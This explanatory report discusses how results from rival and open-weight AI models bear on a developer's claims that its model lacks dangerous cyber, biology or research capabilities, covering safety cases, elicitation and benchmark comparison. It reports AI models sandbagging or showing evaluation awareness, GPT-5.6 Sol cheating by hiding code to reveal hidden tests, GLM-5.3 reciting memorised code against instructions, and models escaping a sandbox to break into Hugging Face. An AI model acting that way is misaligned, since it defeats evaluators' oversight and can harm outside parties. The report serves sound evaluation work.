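# What rival and open-weight models show about a deployed model's capabilities

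## What an inability claim says, and why other developers' models bear on it

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities before releasing it. They mainly worry that a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, break into well-defended computer systems, or speed up AI research faster than anyone can oversee it. They publish the results in a report called a system card. When a model does badly enough on the tests, the developer may make an inability claim, which is a statement that the model cannot do a specified dangerous thing, even with safeguards removed. The developer may then release the model with lighter protections than it would otherwise need.

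Some months later, another company may release a model of similar size that can do what the first company said its model could not. Or someone may do it with an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The first company's claim then looks weaker, even though its model has not changed and nobody has retested it. A safety team or outside reviewer has to decide how much weaker, and that depends on how the company supported the claim.

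### The safety case

An inability claim is usually the core of a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an explicit, step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The developer sets objectives that define "safe enough" and argues that the system meets them. It also states the scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can use the model and what protections surround it. The burden of proof is on the developer, so a reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until persuaded otherwise.

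Safety cases come from energy, petrochemicals and transport, where accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that obeying product design rules was enough. Critics think an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the exercise breeds false assurance. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. AI companies have begun to adopt them anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the new processes the company had introduced.

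Besides claiming inability, a developer can argue that a model is safe because safeguards stop it from doing harm (a control argument) or because it would behave well even though it could do harm (a trustworthiness argument). The difference matters for Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A claim that Fable will not help with an attack is about its safeguards, but a claim that Fable is unable to help must also hold for Mythos, because it is about the underlying model.

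### From the risk to the test result

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out a step-by-step inability argument for cyberattacks. They present it as a proof of concept and warn that some of its claims could prove false in practice.

The top-level claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Nobody can test that directly, so the template splits it by type of attack. For new kinds of attack, the developer can only monitor after release and keep a procedure ready for revising the case. Conventional attacks are familiar enough to list, so the developer writes risk models for them, each specifying an attacker, a way of doing harm and a target. In the running example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", perhaps a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks available, who wants to find and exploit software flaws in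 critical national infrastructure. The danger is that the model raises this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. Developers should cover at least the easiest scenarios, because a model too weak for those is unlikely to be a serious worry in harder ones.

No one can score an AI system directly on a risk model, so the developer chooses proxy tasks, whose results stand in for the real-world ability. Here they are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find or exploit a weakness in a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Grading is easy because the model either retrieves the string or doesn't. Choosing the challenges is harder, because failure on them has to imply that the data analyst would get no serious help, and the people who choose them may have commercial reasons to prefer tasks the model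 does badly on.

Next the developer needs a performance threshold, or pass mark. Ideally it comes from experiments in which non-experts and apprentices attempt the same challenges with only internet search, so that the developer can judge from their scores what level of performance would amount to real help. The developer then tests the model and might find, for instance, that it did not score above the apprentice baseline on the flaw-finding tasks.

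This pass mark is different from a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add protections. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, start to finish, given only a general goal. Solving a set of capture-the-flag challenges is not the same as having either ability, so the developer has to explain in the safety case why a score on the challenges is informative about those abilities.

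In the last step of the chain, the developer has to show that there was enough elicitation, which is the effort (prompts, tools, fine-tuning, computing budget) that testers put into getting a model's best performance. Goemans and colleagues also list defeaters for many of the steps. A defeater is a specific reason why the evidence may fail to support the claim, such as the commercial temptation to choose tasks that make the model look weak. The defeaters around elicitation are the most troublesome.

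### Why a failed test proves less than a passed one

If the model retrieves the flag, that shows it can do the task, unless the answer leaked or the grader was faulty.

Much less follows from a model failing a capability test than from it passing. A safety case needs to know the highest score the model could reach with any elicitation method available to an attacker. Testers try only some methods, so their best score is a lower bound on that number. A best score above the pass mark refutes the inability claim. A score below it could come from a model that can do the task or from one that can't, so it is evidence of inability only if we also assume that nobody could get a much higher score.

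That premise can fail in two ways. One is under-elicitation, where a model scores below its true ability because the testers did not draw that ability out. How much effort is enough depends on the attacker in the risk model. Modest prompting may show what a novice could get from the model, but testing what a state could get requires custom tools and fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task). Testers should keep revising their methods until they see no more spurious failures and extra effort brings little improvement. Even then, as Goemans and colleagues point out, a state may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on that the testers have never seen.

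Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues regarded it as hypothetical, thought the models of the day were very unlikely to be capable of it, and considered it less relevant where the worry is human misuse. That position is harder to hold now. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), no other recent Claude model has remarked as often as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that it might be taking a test, and Anthropic says this makes the two models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. This does not prove sandbagging, since a model can suspect a test and still do its best, but evaluators can no longer assume that a model cannot tell when it is being tested. Fine-tuning on worked solutions helps against both problems, though it can miss an ability that the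 model would use through a method the examples do not cover.

Whatever the cause, the result is a latent capability, an ability the model has that testing has not shown. It is hard to know from inside the company whether a model has one, because the testers have already tried what they could think of.

### Where rival models enter

Other developers' models are useful evidence because people working with them try techniques that a model's own testers may not have thought of. Goemans and colleagues advise evaluators to monitor public AI agent leaderboards, code repositories and preprints to learn which enhancements work on similar deployed models. If a new way of letting a model run and correct its own code sharply raises a comparable system's score, testers who never tried it have not finished testing. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that evaluators never see every improvement, and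 that some actors have reasons to keep theirs private. They therefore recommend setting thresholds low enough that a moderate surprise in the real world would not make the model dangerous.

Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case includes a similar margin for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Once actual gains exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new case. Anyone with access to any model can discover such gains, so the first sign that they have exceeded the margin may well come from another developer's model.

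The template uses rivals only as a source of methods, and has no step in which a rival's score counts as evidence about the developer's own model. The closest it has is a suggestion to track how performance changes with scale within one model family, as a check against sudden jumps. Counting rivals' scores as evidence would be a natural extension, which an example with invented numbers can illustrate. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a model has some ability, and thinks the developer's test would miss it three times in ten. If the model fails the test, the probability falls from 50% to about 23%. Then a similar model from another company shows the ability, and the reviewer decides that 80% would have been a better starting point. With the same test result, the probability is now about 55%. If the rival succeeded with a technique that the developer never tried, three in ten was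 also too low an estimate of how often the test misses the ability. At six in ten, the probability is 71%. How far one model's success should move the starting figure depends on how alike the models are, and is hard to judge.

Rival models also affect what counts as "uplift". In the template, uplift means that an attacker with the model performs like an attacker of a higher tier, so it depends on how well the attacker performs without the model. Goemans and colleagues' account of the ideal baseline experiment mentions technical non-experts who rely solely on internet search, but their list of definitions gives the same group access to commercial AI models and basic AI-enabled tools. The difference hardly mattered while commercial models were weak. Once a strong model is on sale or free to download, the same test result can count as large uplift over internet search and almost none over the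 tools these attackers already use.

### The claims in force in late 2026

OpenAI's list of inability claims shrank quickly during 2026. In July it judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached Critical in cybersecurity, because in testing they could not carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on hardened targets, and that none reached High in AI self-improvement. In August it said it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its next model. By 17 November, the date of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI made neither claim for its strongest model. It did not withdraw its claims about GPT-5.6, but they would have been false of the stronger models it had since trained.

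| Area | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 (July) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 (November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High, below Critical | Critical, the top level | The company's strongest cyber model, with restricted access |
| Biology and chemistry | High | High | Below CB-2 |
| AI research | Below High | High | Below "Autonomy Threat Model 2" |

GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, is also Critical in cybersecurity, but OpenAI places it below High in self-improvement. GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, a Polish news report, lists the version of GPT-6.2 that went into ordinary ChatGPT conversations on 23 November as Critical in cybersecurity and High in the other two areas, including self-improvement.

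The inability claim that both companies still make concerns novel biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the September predecessor of Mythos 5.2, defines CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic accepts that the model has reached CB-1 and judged, with "some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2.

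The November evidence for the same claim is less clear. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the newsletter writer thezvi cites an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Thezvi agrees that the model is below CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what number would have put it above. If no score would refute the claim, a competitor's higher score cannot be used to test it either.

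OpenAI's case that GPT-6.2 Astra is not Critical in biology has the same gap in one place. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on a simulated laboratory test run by the firm Sequitur Research. It also quotes the verdict of two experts in pandemic science, who tried to get new threat ideas from a version of the model without safeguards and found it weak at combining known concepts into novel scenarios. They deliberately used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an adversary without specialised knowledge. By the template's standard, that is adequate elicitation for such an adversary, but it gives little evidence about what a trained biologist with time and good tools could get from the model.

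Other results in the card are mixed. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi reports that scores on OpenAI's own High-level biology tests fell slightly from the previous Astra, while Sequitur found large improvements. His best guess is that the model recognised the tests and in effect sandbagged. That is an outsider's inference, and tests that measure different things could disagree just as much without sandbagging. But OpenAI reports more signs of evaluation awareness in this model than in its predecessor, and says it has begun to prepare for crossing the Critical threshold in biology.

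The dispute over AI research capability already involves a comparison between models. Anthropic holds that Mythos 5.2 does not reach Autonomy Threat Model 2, which depends on how much the model speeds up the company's own research. thezvi disagrees. He cites METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, which had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3. He acknowledges that the estimate refers to a different internal model, so his objection depends on the two being reasonably close in capability, as he believes they are.

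### Two questions to keep apart

News of a rival's success raises two questions, and people tend to answer one with evidence for the other.

The question is whether the developer's own model has the capability. Suppose company A reported that its model could not break into a hardened network without human help, and then company B's model, about the same size, does so with scaffolding that lets it retry failed steps. Company A can investigate whether its model can do the same by giving it that scaffolding and running the test again.

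The marginal-risk question is whether it matters if the model has the capability, given what others already offer. Suppose A reruns the test and its model now gets in, but an open-weight model that does the same has been free to download for six months. The extra harm from releasing A's model without new protections would depend on what attackers can already get, how well it works and what it costs them, which further tests of A's model alone cannot show.

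A "yes" to the evidential question does not settle the marginal-risk question, or vice versa. If attackers can download an equivalent model, A's inability claim may matter less, but it is no more likely to be true. If A's model does lack the ability, the claim is correct but gives no protection against someone who uses the downloadable model instead.

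## Checking what the rival model really did

Both questions assume that company B's model did what the news reported. A reviewer should check that first, by finding out who ran the test, which tasks it contained, what tools and how many tokens the model had, whether its safeguards were on, how many attempts it got, and whether it had the answers already or cheated. (Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so a token budget limits how long it can work.) A press report usually covers the early items, but checking whether the model had the answers or cheated often requires the transcripts of the runs.

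### Who ran the test

The developer is often the first to announce a new ability. In August 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) announced that its model GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. The delay may have been sincere caution, but it also helped advertise the model.

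noze's *GLM-5.3* accepted that the model had improved on its predecessor but rejected its claim to first place. It also examined the public register of software flaws that Z.ai had cited. The register held 2,436 findings, of which 53 were public, so outsiders could check about 2% of them. One security company, Clouditera, had submitted 1,364. The total therefore reflects the work of several organisations and is a poor measure of what the model can do.

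Developers also choose which tests to report. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 roughly level with the best American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek had picked. But on a suite CAISI had fixed in advance, V4 trailed them on some reasoning and agent tests, including a set of hacking challenges. Both sets of scores may be accurate, but someone who judged V4's hacking ability from the benchmarks DeepSeek picked would overrate it.

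Competitors test each other's models too. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, has something to gain from showing that a free rival is unsafe. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and never past Claude's. Reviewers can compare Anthropic's assessment of GLM-5.3's capabilities with one that CAISI published twelve days earlier. CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open-weight model for cyber tasks, though about four months behind the leading American systems.

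A competitor can also underrate a model because it doesn't know how to get its best performance. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reports that when the two companies ran safety tests on each other's models in 2025, Anthropic admitted its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools.

An outside body that runs one suite on many models avoids much of this. SecureBio, which assesses the biological risks of AI, does so with its Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about virology research and laboratory work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) charts the scores of models released since late 2023 alongside an expert baseline of 21.6%, so any developer with a model on the chart can compare it with rivals on the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%, roughly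 three points above GPT-6 Astra and close to Claude Opus 5.5. It also improved modestly on a test about human pathogens but scored lower on molecular biology and on highly specialised biology, two results that a company announcing its own model could leave out.

SecureBio's testing also has limits. The group had 18 days between first access and its final report. OpenAI suggested ways to elicit the model's best performance, though SecureBio kept control of the method. Such advice probably raises scores, and a tester who downloads an open-weight model may not get any, so even a common test suite could slightly underrate open-weight models.

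### Tasks, tools and token budget

Scores reported under the same benchmark name may come from different tasks. CyScenarioBench, a suite from the AI security testing company Irregular, requires a model to plan and carry out attacks with several dependent stages. In October 2026, Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 scenarios. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten, and Realtid's Swedish article *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test* adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12. Both articles note that the tests were not identical, so although GLM-5.3 was clearly behind, the gap between its 23% and GPT-6 Astra's 90% doesn't measure how far.

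The suite is more useful for tracking one kind of model over time. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. GLM-5.2 later completed no scenarios, and Kimi K3 then became the first open-weight model to complete one. Two months later, GLM-5.3 completed three.

The token budget can matter as much as the choice of tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, through simulated attacks at several budgets. AISI found that progress rose by about the same amount each time the budget was multiplied by the same factor, with no sign of levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, without requiring any special skill from the person running the model. Newer models also got further on the same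 budget. On a 32-step attack on a corporate network, the average at 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 steps for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. If company A tested its model with 10 million tokens and company B used 100 million, some of the difference in their scores is due to the budget, and A can find out how much by rerunning its test with 100 million tokens.

In November 2026 the evaluation company Vals compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of WIRED's reporting, describes two simulated company networks. In one, the model had to break in through a public website, and in the harder one, it had to compromise one company to reach another. OpenAI's model met about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's met 73%.

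The average scores don't show where the two models differ. In the harder scenario, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). According to the Russian site The Geek, the overall scores of 81% for OpenAI's model and 73% for DeepSeek are averages over the two tests. If both tests count equally, DeepSeek scored about 78% on the easier one and OpenAI's model about 75%. A developer whose claim concerns simple break-ins should therefore worry more about DeepSeek's result than the overall gap suggests, and one whose claim concerns attacks that pass from one organisation to another should worry less. Meeting 21 of 31 objectives also doesn't mean that DeepSeek completed the attack.

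An attempt with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for GPT-6 Sol, so an attacker could run DeepSeek at least five times for the price of one GPT-6 Sol attempt. Comparing the models per attempt leaves out this advantage. The extra attempts would help if DeepSeek failed at different points each time, but much less if it always got stuck at the same step.

### Safeguards on or off

A refusal doesn't show that a model can't do a task. To use a rival model's results as evidence of capability, testers therefore need a version with safeguards removed, or at least a score that separates refusals from wrong answers.

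SecureBio tested whether an agent could evade the screening of DNA orders, using variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model. The variant without biological safeguards, which OpenAI calls "railfree", scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version. An early variant with only the separate biological filters switched off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused them all. Testing only that updated variant would not have shown what the underlying model could do.

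SecureBio's scores on its knowledge tests leave out the questions that a model refused. That is better than marking refusals as wrong, but if a model tends to refuse the harder questions, its score will be too high.

People who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards, however well these resist hostile prompts, as CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2. A poor result caused by refusals is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker could get from the model. This problem did not arise with GLM-5.3, which refused none of Irregular's tasks. But Irregular tested the model as released, and an attacker could train it further.

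### How many attempts

Irregular counted a scenario as completed if GLM-5.3 succeeded at least once. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can do a task at all, but it gives a higher figure than the average success rate. A model that succeeds in 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model completed nine out of ten scenarios on CyScenarioBench, but its average success rate was 59%. If one company reports averages and another reports tasks solved at least once, the second company's model will look stronger even if the two are equally capable.

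The number of attempts also affects how much a small difference means. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 50 of 410 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 56, which the press reported as 12% and 14%. With that many attempts, chance alone would often produce a gap of six. It's therefore reasonable to say that the two models performed about equally well on this test, but not that Mythos Preview was better.

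### Memory and cheating

Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that testers had deliberately inserted into open-source code. Irregular reviewed the transcripts and found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. This code sometimes gave an early clue and sometimes only supported a finding the model had already reached. Irregular had seen the same behaviour in closed models, and cutting off internet access does not prevent it.

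In this kind of test, a model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered version and notice the difference. That comparison would not expose a flaw that was already in the original, which is what an attacker usually hopes to find.

The finding weakens the inference from GLM-5.3's flaw-finding score, but we don't know by how much. Suppose a model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and memory contributes to 40 of the successes. Without memory, it might have succeeded anywhere between 10 and 50 times. A reviewer should treat the score as that range until someone repeats the test on code the model can't have seen. Two models could also score differently only because one saw more of the code in training. In that case, the difference would give company A little information about its own model's ability to find new flaws.

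The 80% figure does not apply to the three completed attack scenarios, which came from another part of the evaluation. A headline such as Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* makes this easy to miss. The cheating took place in yet another set of tests, where the model repeatedly output code from memory after Irregular had told it not to. No instruction forbade this in the flaw-finding runs. The completed scenarios therefore remain good evidence that an open-weight model can string together several stages of an attack. In them, the model moved between machines, automated remote desktops and repaired its own scripts, all of which would be hard to do by recalling an answer.

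Sometimes the result depends almost entirely on how testers score cheating. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counted it as cheating when the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. In one case, the model concealed code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it.

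| How METR scored the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the standard method. Counting cheats as successes makes its estimate more than twenty times higher. Each method rests on an assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Marking a cheat as a failure underrates a model that could have solved the task honestly, and marking it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out isn't neutral either, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks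 that matter most to the estimate.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR didn't base it on the time horizon, so a competitor should not cite the 11.3 hours as evidence for it. METR also disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though it says the review changed none of its conclusions.

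An attempt that is worthless as a benchmark score can still be evidence of a dangerous ability. ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills from the University of California, Berkeley, has a mechanism for detecting shortcuts because its designers expected models to look for them. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that during an ExploitGym evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the company Hugging Face in search of answers. Their ExploitGym results from those runs would be invalid, but breaking into a real company is stronger evidence of hacking ability than a good score would have been.

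### Zero Energy, taken through the checks

In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network. They are the strongest evidence so far that a model can attack a hardened network by itself, but they came with an unusually full list of caveats. Anyone with a similar model will have to work out which conclusions still hold given those caveats.

AISI spent five months building the network with help from the security company SpecterOps, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. The network represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no planted route for the attacker to find. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started on a computer with network access but no login credentials. Their only guidance was the goal of obtaining the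 password hash (a scrambled form of the password) of the main administrator account in the research part of the network.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions was at least 78%. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. At the same price per token, the fastest run used over 20 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have missed even that success.

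The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team, human or AI, to respond to an intrusion. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it did not work well in the simulation. The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.

There was also a mistake in the set-up: a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outward-facing machine. AISI described the result as "a position of assumed compromise" in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. By METR's definition, exploiting such a bug could count as cheating. That label is hard to justify in a hacking test, because real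 routers are misconfigured too and finding the mistake is part of an attacker's job. But because of the error, the test is evidence of what the models can do from inside a network, and much weaker evidence that they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately.

If GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network, the error did not make the task easy for every strong model, and the gap between Sol and the Astra models is real. Sol's failure also fits OpenAI's July judgement that the model was below Critical in cybersecurity. Another company whose model is close to GPT-6 Astra should now doubt a claim that its model cannot take over a hardened network from a foothold inside it. The result gives the company less reason to doubt a claim that its model cannot evade an active security team, because AISI did not test that.

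AISI regards the results as a minimum, because better tools, larger budgets or a human guiding the model might all have improved them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Which way the errors point

Some of these errors make a rival look stronger than it is and others make it look weaker, so it helps to sort them before deciding whether to believe a result.

| Error in the rival's test | Effect on its apparent ability | What would settle it |
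|---|---|---|
| The developer chose the benchmarks | Overstates | Scores on a suite fixed in advance |
| The model had seen the code or answers | Overstates | New or unpublished tasks |
| The model started too far in, or nobody defended the network | Overstates success in real attacks | A rerun from the intended start, with defenders |
| Small token budget or unsuitable tools | Understates | Results at several budgets, with the developer's own tools |
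| Refusals marked as failures | Understates | A version without safeguards |
| Cheating | Overstates if it counts as success, may understate if it counts as failure | Transcripts, and a score under each rule |

Testing a rival model with its safeguards disabled gives the right answer about what it shows of the deployed model's capabilities. But if the rival is a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, the result overstates what an ordinary customer could get from it, so it needs correcting before anyone uses it to judge marginal risk. Results from an open-weight model need little correction.

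An error that affects two models equally distorts a comparison between them less than it distorts either score. If both models remember some of the test code, the one that finds more flaws may still be better at finding them. But this holds only if the error is equal, and testers seldom know how much of the code each model saw in training.

The two errors also have unequal consequences. If company A believes an overstated result, it spends time and money retesting a model that was never dangerous. If it dismisses a result that was sound or understated, a false inability claim stays in force and the model's protections remain too weak. A safety team whose own claim is in doubt is also likely to look harder for signs that the rival's result was overstated, since that would let the team keep its claim. One safeguard is to have someone outside the team look for reasons why the rival might be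 better than reported.

When the size of an error is unknown, the reviewer can treat the result as a range, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the upper end of that range would cast doubt on company A's claim, A should rerun its own test under the rival's conditions before spending much time pinning down the rival's exact score.

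## Choosing which models count as comparable

A sound result from company B's model may still reveal little about company A's model, because the two may not be alike. A comparator is another model whose results help reviewers judge what the developer's model can probably do. News reports often describe such a model as being of "similar scale", which could refer to its number of parameters, training compute, release date or scores on general benchmarks. People also treat two models as alike when one company used the other's model in training. Two models can match on some of these measures and differ widely on others.

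### Number of parameters

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Among models of the same generation and design, those with more parameters are usually more capable. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can count its parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, according to *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Companies that keep their weights private rarely publish parameter counts, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a closed model is larger or smaller than K3.

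A larger model can also be worse. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits earlier guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) accepts that parameters, training data and computing power are sometimes useful guides, but warns that they have limited precision and an uncertain relationship to what a model can do.

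### Training compute

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations used to train a model. According to Epoch AI, it correlates strongly with general ability across many models. But two models with equal compute can still differ in ability, as the history of GPT-5 shows.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 probably needed less compute than its predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. The explanation is how OpenAI divided the compute between pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, and post-training, in which it learns from narrower material, such as problems with a reward for correct answers. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September of that year, researchers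 found ways to get much larger gains from extra post-training, which let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance.

In Epoch's illustration, $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of old-style post-training produce about the same result as $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new kind, so the second model costs about a ninth as much. Epoch describes the tenfold saving in pre-training as a rough estimate that depends on the benchmark. That dependence matters as much to a reviewer as the size of the saving, because post-training improves the skills a company chooses to train. Two models with the same total compute could differ a lot in hacking ability if only one was trained heavily on programming and security exercises.

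It is also unclear what to count as a model's training compute. A company can use a large model to write training material for a small one, and the small model's total may or may not include the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 cover only the final training run. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research, some of which would have improved those models.

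Companies seldom disclose how they divide their compute, and a comment under Epoch AI's announcement of its capability index noted that data are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones. A reviewer is therefore unlikely to find a public compute estimate good enough for matching the closed models of 2026. The estimates that exist sort models only coarsely: Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and those models will vary widely in ability.

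### Release date

Developers learn from each other's methods, so models released at about the same time tend to have similar abilities. Release date is also the one measure everyone knows. Its main weakness for choosing comparable models is that open-weight models trail closed ones by an amount that depends on the skill.

AISI tested this on 70 narrow hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released 4.3 months earlier. On the longer attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse on the longer attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't the strongest closed model at the time. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so open-weight models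 were catching up.

Epoch AI found that open-weight models have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months on general ability since January 2026. On hacking, however, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had been six to seven months earlier. Someone who applied the general lag to a hacking claim would choose closed models that were too new for the comparison.

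Because of the lag, a newer open-weight model can also be evidence of what an older closed model can do. Suppose company A released a leading closed model in March and an open-weight model shows a new hacking skill in August. The five-month gap is a weak reason for A to dismiss the result. If open-weight models trail by six or seven months on hacking, leading closed models from January or February could probably do the same thing, and A's model is newer than those. The lag varies a lot around the average, so A has reason to retest its model but not proof that it has the skill.

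### General benchmark scores

A general index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch's Capabilities Index uses nearly 40, and its scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An index measures ability directly, while parameters and compute are only indirect evidence of it. Anyone can look up a model's score once the model has enough public results.

Benchmark scores can help identify comparable models because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 between benchmarks in different fields. (Another Epoch page swaps these two figures.) Epoch warns that the correlations are inflated when a benchmark covers models from a wide range of dates, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. A reviewer usually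 compares models from the same few months, for which the correlation is probably weaker.

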